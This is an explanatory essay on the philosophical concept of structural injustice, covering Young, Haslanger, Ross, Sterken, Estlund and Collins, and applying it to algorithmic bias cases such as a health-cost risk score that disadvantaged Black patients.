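# Structural injustice and the harms of artificial intelligence

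## What structural injustice is

Structural injustice is a concept in political philosophy for a wrong that arises from the ordinary workings of a society. Laws, markets, institutions and habits combine so that some groups face serious harm while others gain freedom to live as they choose, and most of the people whose actions contribute to this result have done nothing blameworthy. The American philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the version of the idea that most writers now use, in lectures and articles from 2003 onwards and in *Responsibility for Justice*, which was unfinished when she died in August 2006 and was published in 2011. In a review of the book, Risse (2011) notes that it mentions the financial collapse of 2008, so someone else must have edited or added to the text.

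Other philosophers have since applied the idea to colonialism, gender inequality and climate change, as Bulgan and Gentile (2024) report in *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory*. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) also use it, because many of the harms that worry them have no obvious wrongdoer to blame, whether a person or an organisation.

### Sandy

*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young 2003) gives a full version of Young's main example, which is invented. Sandy, a white single mother of two, rents an apartment in the centre of an American city. A developer buys the building to turn it into condominiums. At first she does not much mind, because the place is falling apart, the rent seems too high, and she spends more than three hours a day on the bus to and from her job as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. So she looks for an apartment closer to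 work.

Most of the homes near the mall are single-family houses, and she can't afford the few apartments there. Most suburban apartments in her price range are on the other side of the city. An agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to arrange viewings. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. She will evidently need a car, so she spends her savings on the down payment. After two months of searching, with the eviction deadline close, she settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from work, where the children will share the bedroom and she will sleep on a fold-out bed. Then she learns that the landlord requires a deposit of three months' rent, as is typical there. She no longer has the money, and the family may soon have nowhere to live.

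Nobody in the story behaves badly. Even the landlord may have sold the building because he could not afford to maintain it properly, a detail that Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, take from another of Young's papers. Young still holds that Sandy suffers an injustice. Sandy is a steady employee and a careful parent, so the trouble is not her own fault. A shortage of decent, affordable housing is also predictable in a city with a healthy market economy and no large-scale non-profit building, and it results from ordinary planning, lending, investment and land regulation.

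Young's argument relies heavily on the step from "socially caused" to "unjust", but she does not really argue for that step in the lecture. She says in a footnote that she lacks the space to defend her line between social causes and bad luck, and she assumes that Sandy's condition is unjust. Philosophers still dispute whether there can be a wrong without a culprit.

### The definition

The 2011 book gives a general definition of structural injustice, which the philosopher Jonathan Wolff quotes and analyzes in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024). By this definition, structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups "under systematic threat of domination or deprivation" of the means to develop and use their capacities, while enabling other people to dominate or giving them a wide range of opportunities to develop and use their own.

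"Social processes" means that the cause is many institutions and people acting at once, rather than a single decision. The injustice affects "large groups" because hundreds of thousands of Americans are in some version of Sandy's position. If a cousin had lent her the deposit, Sandy would have had a home, but the position would still have existed. "Threat" means that the injustice exists before anyone sleeps in the street. Wolff welcomes this because it lets severe vulnerability count even if the harm never happens. Domination is being subject to power that one cannot control. Deprivation is losing the chance to become and do things, with or without a loss of income.

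Young's definition also mentions people who gain. An earlier wording, in Young (2005), *Responsibility and Global Justice*, gave them "an abundance of resources" where the book refers to opportunities, but both versions pair the people who lose with others who are better placed. Wolff doubts that this belongs in a definition. Domination may well need a dominator, at least in the standard case, but a social process can leave some people much worse off without leaving anyone better off. And if somebody does profit from Sandy's trouble, that person would seem to owe her something, which removes the puzzle that made her case interesting. Wolff therefore prefers to read Young's sentence as giving one sufficient condition for structural injustice, so that cases in which nobody gains can still qualify.

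That seems the better reading, though it makes little difference in Sandy's case, where landlords do benefit from high rents. It matters much more for applying the concept to a loss that everyone shares.

### The structure in structural injustice

A social structure is the lasting network of positions, rules, resources and habits that shapes what the people in it can do. Young drew her account of social structure from several social theorists. In her chapter of the same volume, the political theorist Maeve McKeown identifies four features in Young's account.

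Structure is an objective constraint on people. Planners decided long ago where the highways and rail lines would run, and those routes limit Sandy's search for a home. Structure also relates positions to one another. There are tenants only because there are landlords, and what a tenant can do depends on what a landlord may do. The head of a zoning board also has a position in this network and faces constraints.

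Young next claims that structure exists only in action. She draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens's idea that people keep a structure going by acting on its rules. Sandy wants to live in a suburb partly because people generally regard suburbs as more comfortable. When enough people act on that belief, the suburbs gain better schools and shops, some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money, and the belief comes true. Finally, structure produces results that nobody intended. Separate decisions about buying, lending and building together lead a sizeable number of city dwellers to skimp on food and dental care to pay the rent, though presumably no one wants this.

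McKeown thinks it is a mistake to say that structures exist "only in action." The landlord owns the building, and the state backs his right to sell it, before he and Sandy interact. If structures existed only while people were acting them out, it would be hard to see how they could give one person power over another in advance. Young had noticed a similar problem. In the 2003 lecture, she says that talk of rules and resources makes structure sound too much like the product of individual intentions, and she adds the physical remains of past decisions, such as the highways, to her account. Young could probably have relied just as well on a weaker claim, which McKeown accepts, that structures last because people keep acting in ways that sustain them. McKeown also doubts that the results are always as innocent as Young suggests, so she sorts structural injustices into pure, avoidable and deliberate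 ones.

Social structures are not bad in themselves. Young says that every social structure both constrains and enables people, and that the injustice lies in how it does so and in how this affects people's opportunities. John Rawls had already made the "basic structure" of society the subject of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which set the terms for most later work on justice. Young agreed with the intuition but thought Rawls had treated the basic structure as one special part of society, when all social interaction should be open to judgement. Risse found no concern of Young's that Rawls's principles could not address, at least in theory.

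### Robbers, bad laws and lightning

Sandy's situation differs from a crime, state oppression and bad luck. In a street robbery, the wrong is what the robber did. Apartheid in South Africa was a wrong of law and policy, in which a ruling group used the state to subordinate Black people. Young's *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), a reprint of a chapter from 1990, treats apartheid as a plain case of tyranny and contrasts it with disadvantages that cannot be ended by removing the rulers or passing a few new laws. A lightning strike, Young's own example of bad luck, injures people without wronging them. No one has robbed Sandy and no law singles her out, but people made the arrangements that have trapped her and could make different ones.

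Real cases are less clear-cut. Bulgan and Gentile vary the story with Jane, a single mother who loses her job, moves her children into public housing, and then loses that home to an earthquake. The earthquake is bad luck, but it is much less obvious that bad luck explains why Jane in particular is left with nowhere to go.

Structural injustice is even harder to distinguish from bad policy. Virginia Mantouvalou, a scholar of labour law who also writes in Browne and McKeown, objects that Young places too little blame on the state. She compares Sandy with the real case of Marcell, who tries to work, get off welfare and earn a degree, but is kept in poverty by the welfare bureaucracy. She traces cases like his to identifiable legal rules that each appear legitimate but leave workers open to exploitation. This is a good objection, and it suggests that "structural" is often a matter of degree.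 Young acknowledged that some people in the housing market cheat or act ruthlessly, but argued that the shortage would persist even if they reformed. She therefore looked for a kind of responsibility that does not depend on blame, which she called the social connection model.

### Oppression and domination

In 1990, well before she wrote about Sandy, Young argued that philosophers had reduced justice to who gets which goods and had neglected how institutions organise decisions, work and culture. She proposed that injustice consists mainly of two constraints, domination and oppression. Domination, in this early work, is a systematic limit on a group's ability to determine its own actions. Oppression is an institutional limit on a group's ability to develop and exercise its capacities and to express its needs, thoughts and feelings. Oppression in this sense does not require a tyrant, and can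 result from what Young called "the everyday practices of a well-intentioned liberal society".

She did not believe that a single description could fit women, Black Americans, old people, disabled people and the working class alike, so she divided oppression into five "faces". The summary in Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young’s Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) is a handy guide to them:

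- Exploitation is a steady transfer of the results of one group's labour to the benefit of another.
- Marginalisation shuts people out of the system of work, and with it out of useful participation in social life.
- Powerlessness is the condition of those who must take orders and hardly ever give them, and whose work leaves little room for skill or judgement.
- Cultural imperialism turns a dominant group's experience into the norm, which stereotypes everyone else and also makes them invisible.
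- Violence, as a face of oppression, includes the knowledge that one is liable to attack simply for belonging to a group.

Any one of the faces of oppression is enough to make a group oppressed, and many groups suffer several. Young refused to rank them, although she called marginalisation perhaps the most dangerous. She also held that for every oppressed group, another group is privileged in relation to it, even where no group sets out to oppress. The pairing of losers and gainers that troubles Wolff was therefore in her account from the start. Her later definition, which refers to "domination or deprivation", is recognisably a shorter form of the old pair.

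### Two parts, and why writers on AI wanted them

Himmelreich and Lim distinguish two parts of the theory of structural injustice that Young's examples combine. The analytical part explains how an outcome came about. It uses structural explanation, which accounts for what happens to people by their position in a structure rather than by their own traits or choices. Social scientists often use this kind of explanation. The evaluative part is a theory of justice, which explains why the outcome is wrong.

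A harm can easily have a structural explanation without being an injustice. Wolff imagines millions of shoppers who start to buy online, and so harm hundreds or thousands of existing shops. The explanation is structural, but few people would say that shopkeepers who still make a decent profit have suffered an injustice. Injustice requires something more, and Wolff offers some candidates: the harm falls on a group that was already disadvantaged, it upsets plans that people had good reason to rely on, or it is grossly out of proportion. Sandy's case meets at least the first condition. Himmelreich and Lim mostly take the evaluative part as given, much as Young did in her lecture, so a reader who rejects their view of justice could accept all of their explanations without sharing their verdicts.

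They use "AI" to mean statistical methods that use machine learning to make predictions or decisions from data. A machine-learning model is, roughly, a mathematical formula with a great many adjustable numbers. Engineers collect facts about past cases whose outcomes are known, rather than writing a rule for every case. A training program runs the formula on these records, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can predict the outcome of a new case, based on whatever patterns in the old records went with each outcome. The language models behind chatbots begin in much the same way, but their records are passages of text and the outcome to predict is the next word or piece of a word.

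Suppose a company trains a model on its own past hiring decisions. The model learns to predict whom the company's managers hired rather than who would have done the job well. If managers tended to pass over applicants like Lakisha for applicants like Emily (Himmelreich and Lim borrow the names from a well-known experiment on hiring and race), the model is likely to give applicants like Lakisha low scores. Deleting the names may not help much, because an address or a school can also correlate with race. The engineers may have meant well, and the manager who reads the score may believe that the software has removed prejudice from the process. Because these people are in much the same position as the agents and landlords in Sandy's story, the theory developed for her case looked useful for this one too.

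A common idea of fairness is to treat like cases alike, but Himmelreich and Lim point out that in an unjust society it is hard to know which cases are alike. Suppose a company hired Emily and turned Lakisha down. The manager may have rejected Lakisha because of her race. Or Emily may have been better qualified, perhaps because she went to a better school, in a neighbourhood where Lakisha's parents could not have found a home. The company recorded only that Lakisha was not hired, so its records don't show which explanation is right.

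## How to tell whether a harm has a structural cause

Choosing between the two explanations of Lakisha's rejection requires a clearer idea of what a structural explanation is. *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2015), by the MIT philosopher Sally Haslanger, gives the account that later writers argue with.

### The treat in the ball

Haslanger gives the example of stuffing a treat into a ball and throwing it for her dog, only for the ball to roll over the lip of a hill into a gully. It is much easier to explain why the treat is in the gully by saying that it was in a ball and the ball rolled downhill than by tracing its path through the air and down the slope, bump by bump. This explanation is also more stable, since it would still hold if she had thrown a bit higher or the wind had been stronger, and she can learn from it to catch the ball next time. If she had thrown a loose handful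 of treats, saying that a treat was part of the handful would explain almost nothing, because the treats in a handful don't constrain each other.

Her next example, from Alan Garfinkel's book *Forms of Explanation* (1981), is closer to social life. A teacher decides in advance that a class of fifty will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A. She wrote an original and thoughtful exam, but that can't be the whole reason, because others may have done so too. She got the A because her exam was the best and there was only one A to get, however hard the class studied. Without the curve, fifty students and three grades would allow 3^50 outcomes, or about 7 × 10^23. The curve allows about 3 × 10^15, roughly one in 230 million of those.

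Haslanger distinguishes a position, which she calls a node, from the person who occupies it. Facts about Mary help to explain why she came first rather than Bob, but not why forty-nine people had to miss out. Explaining that requires asking why such a position exists and who ends up in it, rather than why a particular person ended up there. In Sandy's case, this means looking beyond her savings and her choice of apartment to zoning, rents and bus routes, and to the reasons why some people rather than others become low-paid tenants without a car.

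### Lisa and Larry

The main social example in the paper adapts work by the feminist philosophers Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd. Larry and Lisa are equally intelligent, educated and experienced at work. They have equal power in the relationship and no prejudices about who should do what at home. They have a baby and can't afford decent childcare where they live, so one of them has to cut back on paid work. Women there earn on average 75 per cent of what men earn. Unless the couple have reason to think they are unusual, they can expect to lose 100 dollars of pay if Larry stays home for every 75 they would lose if Lisa did, so Lisa quits her job.

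The damage builds up afterwards. Larry gains experience and earning power while Lisa falls behind. Nobody pays her for the work at home, and divorce law in their society does not divide wealth evenly, so she has less power in the relationship than before and would find it harder to leave. Employers see many women in Lisa's position and come to expect women to quit or hold back at work, so they keep the demanding, well-paid jobs for men, or for women who can prove themselves exceptional. That preserves the wage gap, and the next couple faces the same financial choice.

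Why did Lisa quit? She wanted what was best for her family, but presumably so did Larry. Haslanger points out that the question can mean different things. If it means "why Lisa rather than Larry?", the answer has to include the wage gap. If it means "why quit, rather than find another way to look after Lulu?", the answer has to include the lack of childcare. Haslanger concludes that quitting was Lisa's "only real option". This is a little strong, because the story mentions part-time work, but the couple's options were certainly poor.

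Another mother, Mona, might have a different upbringing and temperament and still make the same choice in the same position. The structural explanation covers both women, while one based on Lisa's psychology covers only Lisa. The structural explanation also changes how the outcome looks morally. If women earn less because they happen to prefer raising children, other people should probably respect that. It is harder to accept an arrangement in which the sensible choice for each woman helps to keep women as a group worse off.

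### Do people's choices do all the work?

Individualists about social science hold that an explanation of what people do must end in their beliefs and desires. If Lisa quits her job because of a wage gap, she must first know about the gap, work out what it means for her and decide to leave, so the structural explanation looks like shorthand for a psychological one. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit put the worry this way in 1992: it is unclear how structural factors could affect people unless people become aware of them.

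Haslanger answers with a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Clyde stands up when the Queen enters the room. Her entrance is the triggering cause, which explains why he stood at that moment but not why he stood rather than clapped. The structuring cause explains why he stood rather than clapped, because Clyde is her subject and etiquette requires subjects to stand. Similarly, Lisa's decision triggered her resignation, but the structure had already determined her options. Some limits don't depend on what anyone believes. Whatever they think, Haslanger can't cook idli, a steamed South Indian cake, without an idli steamer, and Lisa can't send Lulu to a nursery if there isn't one.

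The missing nursery and the wage gap result from other people's choices, as an individualist could point out, but those people's social positions shape their choices too. An employer who expects women to leave their jobs is responding to a pattern he did not create, and tracing the choices further back leads to more people whose positions shape what they choose. Individualism may be a poor guide to what needs to change, even if it is right that societies consist of individuals.

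Jackson and Pettit did accept some structural explanations, through a compromise called programme explanation. *Understanding Abstracting Structural Explanations*, a philosophy paper that tries to unify these accounts, retells their example of someone heating a flask of water until it breaks. One particular molecule broke the flask by hitting the glass in the right spot, but if it had missed, another would very probably have broken it. The temperature made it likely that some molecule would break the flask, so it "programmes" for the result without itself striking the glass, rather as software ensures a result that the circuits carry out.

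On this view, the wage gap and the lack of childcare make it very likely that some train of thought will lead Lisa to resign, whether it starts with a bank statement or a talk with her mother. The structural explanation is therefore useful even if, as the individualist holds, only thoughts and actions cause anything. Haslanger considers this account inadequate but doesn't argue the point in her paper.

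Lauren Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, thinks the compromise is unnecessary because structures can be causes. She relies on the interventionist theory of causation associated with James Woodward, in which X is a cause of Y if, in some background conditions, an intervention that changed X would change Y. Her main example, taken from another of Haslanger's papers, is Jason, a poor man who takes the first bus, a 45-minute ride, to a factory shift that starts at six in the morning. The city cuts the route, the manager has no other shift for him, and he loses his job. Jason would have kept the job if the city had kept the route, so the loss of the bus is a cause by the same standard that scientists apply elsewhere, and showing this doesn't require finding a mechanism by which a missing bus physically acts on people.

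Ross rejects the dog-treat part of Haslanger's account. One can't move the ball without moving the treat inside it, so it is hard to see the ball's movement as a separate cause of the treat's. The limits that the bus service placed on what Jason could do explain why he lost his job. He is also part of a family, a church and the population of the Earth, but none of these explains it. Structure and choice are interacting causes, like the battery and switch of a torch, where each makes a difference only if the other is in the right state.

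However, structure has a special role in this partnership as what Ross calls a causal constraint, a cause that limits which outcomes are possible. People usually think of such a constraint as external to the process it limits and relatively fixed compared with the other causes. It guides the outcome instead of triggering it. An extreme constraint leaves no alternative, as with Jason. A strong one makes some choices much harder than others. For example, a person without a car can walk one mile to buy fresh vegetables but is less likely to walk five.

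This definition fits Lisa's case better than the idea of having only one option, because it allows a structure to explain more or less of an outcome. One weakness is that two of its features depend on how people regard a cause, so Jason may see something as fixed when the city's treasurer sees it as a budget item that can be changed. Ross also limits her account to resources and material conditions, such as buses and home loans, and leaves conventions and norms for later work.

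### How large is the structure?

Rachel Sterken (2018), in *The Structures of Social Structural Explanation*, agrees that structure explains why Lisa quit but disputes which structure does. Haslanger sometimes points to the couple, their employers and the lack of childcare, and sometimes to the whole system of gender relations and wage labour. Sterken thinks the local structure is enough. Lisa is the member of this family with the 75 per cent wage, the family can't live on that wage alone, and there is nowhere to leave Lulu. Adding that Lisa is a woman gives more information than the question called for, just as it would to add that Mary, who got the A, is a woman.

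Sterken also considers what would have happened if a colleague had left the week before and Lisa had got a big promotion. Lisa would surely have kept her job. But Sterken defines deep structures as those that would have been the same in most nearby possibilities, so an explanation that refers only to them seems to imply that Lisa would have quit even with the promotion. Sterken warns that a broad reform may never reach Lisa, and that people who theorise for a good cause can easily build the answer they want into the question.

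Sterken seems right about why Lisa quit. Her argument from the promotion is less convincing, because one woman can be lucky even under a wage system that is very hard to change. Haslanger can still say that the broad system affects Lisa through her pay. Haslanger's original question was why women in general remain worse off than men. Answering it with a million local stories, each about a person who happened to be a woman and happened to have the lower wage, would make the pattern look like a coincidence. Sterken allows that paying women less may be a social practice that helps to explain Lisa's choice, but she wants an argument for it.

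Haslanger (2019) replies in *Social Explanation* that the relevance of structure depends on the questions people are asking and the interventions they are considering. This mostly settles the dispute, but it also means that calling a harm "structural" makes little sense without saying which fact about it needs explaining.

### Swap the people, change the structure

A rough test combines Haslanger's point about stability with Ross's point about intervention. A harm has a structural cause if it would persist with different people in the same positions, but would stop if the original people stayed and the structure changed.

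Jason's case passes because any worker on that shift with no car and no money would have lost the job, and restoring the bus would have prevented that. If the bus had been running and Jason had missed it by staying in bed, his case would fail, because most other people would have caught it.

Seeing whether a harm persists when the people are swapped is not enough by itself to show that one person's harm has a structural cause. *Understanding Abstracting Structural Explanations* describes Jill, a new mother who plans to return to work because she is outraged that low pay forces women out. She develops a heart condition after the birth and can't return. Many other mothers in her place would stay home too, which suggests a structural cause. But Jill would still be at home if women's pay rose, so low pay explains the pattern among mothers but not her own case.

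It also matters which part of the structure one changes. If Lisa's town closed the wage gap but childcare stayed unaffordable, one parent in each couple would still have to cut back on work, though there would no longer be a financial reason for it to be the mother. If the town provided affordable childcare but left the wage gap alone, neither parent would have to cut back. Someone who tried only equal pay and saw parents still quitting might wrongly conclude that the harm had no structural cause.

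The test is a thought experiment, so its result is only as reliable as the evidence about what would really happen. That evidence has to come from outside the thought experiment, for example from comparing towns that cut a bus route with similar towns that kept theirs.

A harder problem is deciding what to hold fixed during the swap. Haslanger counts shared beliefs and expectations as part of the structure, but individual people hold them. If the manager who turned Lakisha down is replaced by someone who absorbed the same prejudices in the same town, she still doesn't get the job, but she may if the new manager is free of them. Whether the prejudice belongs to the manager or to the structure presumably depends on how widespread it is and what keeps it going, and the swap alone can't establish either.

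Passing the test does not make a harm unjust. The harm to Wolff's shopkeepers, who lost trade to online shopping, would pass easily. Passing the test does not clear anyone of blame either. Another landlord would also have evicted Sandy, but that does not show that either landlord would have been right to do so.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems use commercial software to identify patients with complex needs, who then get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one widely used program, which affected millions of people and gave each patient a risk score. The study became a standard example of algorithmic bias. The researchers compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score actually were.

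The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The software was biased because it predicted the cost of people's care rather than their illness, and Black patients had less access to care. On average, care for a Black patient cost about 1,800 dollars a year less than care for a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions.

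Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the White patient's care costs $8,000 a year and the Black patient's costs $6,200. A program that ranks patients' need by predicted cost will rank the Black patient lower even if it predicts both figures perfectly, so making its predictions more accurate would not help.

This harm passes the test for a structural cause. Other programmers given the same records and the same instruction to predict cost would probably have built much the same program. Other companies had in effect already shown this, since Obermeyer and colleagues call the program typical of an industry-wide approach. And if Black patients had had equal access to care, cost would have tracked illness about as well for them as for white patients.

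But predicting illness instead of cost would also have stopped the harm. A few people at one company could have made that change, at least for their own product. In Ross's terms, unequal access and the choice to predict cost are interacting causes, and this particular bias required both. Predicting illness would have kept the software from treating poor access to doctors as good health, though access would have remained unequal.

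Andrew Smart and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024), use the case to argue that engineers look for explanations too narrowly. Interpretability tools are methods for finding out how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. A popular one, SHAP, gives each input a number for how far it pushed a particular score up or down. For the hospital software, it would probably have shown that cost mattered a great deal, but it would not have shown why equally ill patients of different races had different costs. Smart and Kasirzadeh say that this requires a socio-structural explanation, which looks outside the model to a history of exclusion, poor access to care and underinvestment in health care for Black communities. They build directly on Haslanger's work and also use the grading curve example.

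In Smart and Kasirzadeh's invented hiring example, a model prefers a male candidate for an executive job. SHAP reports that his ten years of leadership added 0.4 to his score, while a woman's seven years added only 0.2. The model also subtracts 0.1 for each year of a career gap longer than six months, which makes its preference less innocent than those figures suggest. Among the women, 40 per cent have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10 per cent of the men, whose gaps average one year. Across all candidates, women lose an average of 0.10 and men 0.01. Lisa, if she applied, would lose points for having stayed home with Lulu. Smart and Kasirzadeh suggest that once an auditor knows why women have more gaps, the company can limit the credit for unbroken experience, or have a person review candidates whom the model marks down mainly for gaps.

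Smart and Kasirzadeh are right that "why did this patient get a low score?" and "why do equally ill Black patients cost less?" are different questions, and that a tool for answering the first won't answer the second. It is less clear that engineers need a new type of explanation to answer the second. Obermeyer and colleagues had already identified unequal access by checking the scores against a separate measure of health. Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that socio-structural explanations require sociological expertise and are not always useful, but they give no procedure for testing one once someone has proposed it. The 1,800-dollar gap in cost shows that cost and need diverged, but not how much each barrier to care contributed.

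*From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) compares two fictional rejection letters based on SHAP, a tool that identifies which features mattered to a decision. A tech company tells an applicant that one of the main reasons was her attendance at an all-female college, so anyone can see that gender played a part. A bank tells a customer that the main reasons were the age of her oldest account, her four credit cards and her lack of a real estate loan. The bank's letter doesn't mention gender, and SHAP doesn't show the social structure behind the features it identifies. Only a reader who already knows that past discrimination left women with less property will see a connection. Because both letters are invented, they can't show how often real customers would make that connection, and Fahimi and colleagues call for studies of how people use such explanations.

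Fahimi and colleagues also want explanations to guide what people do next, and they borrow a distinction from the mathematician Paola Lopez. When structural inequality makes data misrepresent what they are meant to measure, engineers can repair the system. When the data accurately record an unjust society, the remedy has to be social. Fahimi and colleagues admit that sorting cases this way is "not merely an empirical question". Hiring records with few women in them could be a distorted sample of qualified people or an accurate picture of the tech industry. The hospital data are similarly ambiguous, since they could be accurate about what patients' care had cost and still badly wrong about how ill the patients were.

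## Can there be a wrong without a wrongdoer?

A structural explanation can show why the hospital software gave Black patients less help than equally ill White patients, but not whether anyone wronged the Black patients. Young held that a social structure can itself be a moral wrong even if everyone in it behaves acceptably. The political philosopher David Estlund asked how that could be so in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, a 2020 colloquium draft that he published in final form in the journal *Ethics* in 2024. The philosopher Stephanie Collins quotes the 2024 version at length and replies to it in *Rage Against the Machine*.

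The question is older than Young's theory. The earliest use of the phrase "structural injustice" that Estlund has found is in an October 1971 *New York Times* report about Catholic bishops who wanted to count the injustice of major institutions as sin. Pope John Paul II later agreed that social structures could be sinful, but insisted that the real responsibility lay with individuals.

Estlund cares about the difference between "wrong" and "bad" because of what he calls grievance attitudes, such as resentment and indignation, which make sense only if someone has suffered a wrong. A person who stubs a toe may get angry at the stone, but the stone has not wronged them. If Sandy resents the way her society treats her, it matters a great deal to her whether she is making the same mistake.

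### Reach or grievance

Suppose that injustice always requires a culprit, meaning a person or organisation that has acted wrongly. Then the idea can't reach many of the cases Young developed it for, such as lasting gaps between races or sexes that nobody's misconduct fully explains. If injustice doesn't require a culprit, the idea reaches those cases, but it is no longer clear why anyone should feel resentment about them. In the 2024 article, Estlund calls this the reach/grievance dilemma. His main target is what he calls the hybrid view, which he attributes to Young and Haslanger. On this view, structural injustice doesn't depend on individual wrongdoing but is still a wrong. His case against it runs roughly like this:

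1. Nothing is a wrong unless there is either a culprit or someone whose grievance attitudes are fitting.
2. According to the hybrid view, some structural injustices have no culprit.
3. So these can be wrongs only if grievance attitudes are fitting for some other reason.
4. The structure alone can't be that reason.
5. So anyone who holds the hybrid view has to say what the reason is.

The draft describes three responses to an apparent structural injustice instead of two. One can trace it to culpable individuals, explain how it is a wrong even though no individual is culpable, or concede that it is bad but not wrong. Estlund thinks each response has problems.

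### The hurricane

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Young had written that Sandy's situation was not sheer bad luck, "as though a hurricane had blown her house away". Estlund replies that if a hurricane alone had left Sandy in the same position, with the same savings and the same shortage of apartments, she would have nobody to resent. So the position itself can't make resentment fitting. He thinks the same is true of any social condition that nature could in principle produce.

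Even domination, which looks like something only people can do to each other, can arise without a wrongdoer on an influential account by Philip Pettit. On that account, one person dominates another simply by having a power to interfere that the other doesn't control. In the draft, Estlund imagines a town called Plainville, where a hurricane destroys the agency that enforces the law, and several years pass before anyone can replace it. Until then, the stronger residents could mug the weaker ones without fear of punishment. On Pettit's account, they dominate the weaker ones because of the storm, even if they never rob anybody.

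The draft also describes how a disease could produce a pattern of behaviour. In one town, some business owners tend to hire men, an equal number tend to hire women, and others have no tendency either way. None of them does anything wrong. A long pandemic happens to kill mostly owners in the last two groups. The survivors hire as they did before, so the town's businesses now mostly hire men.

These examples show that a pattern is not enough for a wrong, but Young's definition refers to "social processes", which a hurricane is not. When Estlund restates her definition in the draft, he leaves those words out, and so concludes that a series of hurricanes could satisfy it. He is more careful in the 2024 version, where he calls a condition that nature could produce a "simple structural type" and the same condition with social causes a "complex" one. Structural injustices are complex, so the question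 is how a social cause could make resentment fitting without a culprit. Estlund finds this "far from clear" but doesn't rule it out. The hurricane argument therefore puts the burden of proof on Young's side but doesn't refute her view.

Another example, found only in the 2024 version, does have a social cause. A patient will die unless surgeons cut him open and stitch him up today. Dr Slice can only cut and Dr Patch can only stitch. Both are unwilling, because the patient is Black and they are racists. Slice has an excuse for not cutting, since Patch wouldn't stitch the wound, and Patch has an excuse too, since there will be no wound to stitch. The patient dies, but on Estlund's account neither doctor acted wrongly.

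Slice-and-Patch is an awkward model for Sandy's case, in which nobody need be a bigot. Estlund counts objectionable attitudes as a form of culpability, so the patient's family can resent the doctors' racism. The harder question is whether they can also resent the death, since neither doctor could have prevented it alone.

### Voters, officials and the dead

The simplest response to the dilemma is to deny that there can be a wrong without a wrongdoer. Estlund quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson: "Once everyone has done everything justice requires of them, the world is just." He doesn't assume that she is right, but her claim is harder to reject than it looks, because justice may require people to notice and repair bad arrangements. If Sandy is still about to lose her home, perhaps somebody should have done more, and so has not done everything justice requires. If nobody should have done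 more, it is hard to say what anyone owes her.

This would be a poor account of structural injustice if it left out most of the usual examples, but Estlund thinks it may not, because writers like Young stop looking for culprits too soon. Young shows that Sandy's landlord and others who deal with Sandy directly may be innocent, but she says much less about lawmakers, lobbyists, voters and people who negligently fail to vote. She also lists "thoughtless negligence, sloppiness, indifference" among the sources of injustice that people tend to miss when they look for someone to blame. Estlund replies that people can deserve blame for all of these, just as a driver who speeds past a school can deserve blame without having meant any harm.

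Culprits can also be dead. If a builder ignored the building code and the building collapses many years later, the collapse wrongs the people inside, even if the builder has since died. Estlund thinks much present-day racial inequality may be like this. The philosopher Jorge Garcia argued in 1996 that institutional racism can't begin without racism in some individual's heart, but can outlast it. *Contributing to Historical-Structural Injustice via Morally Wrong Acts* (Page 2021) discusses Alasia Nuti's view that wrongs by individuals and states, along with habits that seem permissible, shape these historical patterns. Looking for culprits also fits the views of critics who think Young's theory lets the guilty off, and of McKeown, who finds blameworthy agents in most structural injustices.

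Suppose nobody did wrong in bringing about Sandy's situation, but officials learned of it and ignored her. They are culpable for ignoring her, but their neglect can't explain what was unjust about her situation before they heard of it. Estlund calls this the "unjust already" problem. A duty to help doesn't prove there was an injustice either, since people also have a duty to help after a hurricane.

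In a conference talk, Matheson Russell (2026) proposed that citizens and institutions have "duties of superintendence" to monitor and manage social systems. Neglecting these duties can make grievance and blame fitting even if no one is culpable for directly causing the outcome. This looks like a promising way around the "unjust already" problem, because people have such duties before anything goes wrong. But it wouldn't help in a society that monitored its systems carefully and still missed something.

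Collins points out that even when a case has culprits, they may be too few, or have done too little wrong, to account for how serious it is. If a million voters each gave housing slightly too little thought, Sandy could be slightly annoyed with each of them, but this hardly seems to capture her complaint. Estlund concedes in the draft that a society may need decades to undo an old structure, or more effort than morality can demand of its members, so it could go on looking unjust while everyone in it did their duty.

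Estlund concluded in 2024 that we should find as many culprits as possible, acknowledge that the rest of the situation is bad, and resent only what the culprits did. He admitted that this leaves the idea of structural injustice "rough and disunified".

### Anger at a structure

Collins thinks that Estlund has misunderstood what a structure is. He treats it as a state of affairs, such as an unequal distribution of homes, that can be separated from whatever caused it. Collins thinks a structure is an object made up of people in roles, much as a statue is made of clay. A housing market, for example, persists while individual landlords and tenants come and go. A hurricane could leave people homeless, but it couldn't be part of a housing market, because a housing market is made up of people in roles.

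This changes the verdict on Slice-and-Patch. The death has a social cause, but Collins says it is a structural injustice only if the doctors' social positions reliably steered them towards refusing, in a way that reduced their blame. Their racism alone doesn't show this, since both doctors might be Black.

Collins then asks what blame is for. Philosophers have suggested that it brings people to a shared moral understanding, that it is a protest, or that it signals commitment to a norm. She proposes that a grievance attitude can be warranted if it serves one of these purposes, which it can do even when its target and audience differ. For example, the target of a woman's anger at patriarchy is the structure, while her audience is the people who keep it going, most of whom have few ways to stop, short of living in isolation. They need not be culprits, but her anger can get them to notice what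 they are part of and gradually make better choices.

Collins argues that people can respond to anger on a structure's behalf, as when a political leader apologises for something the state did centuries ago without admitting personal guilt. She adds that her account doesn't justify resentment of a hurricane, because a hurricane doesn't consist of people and nobody's choices keep it going.

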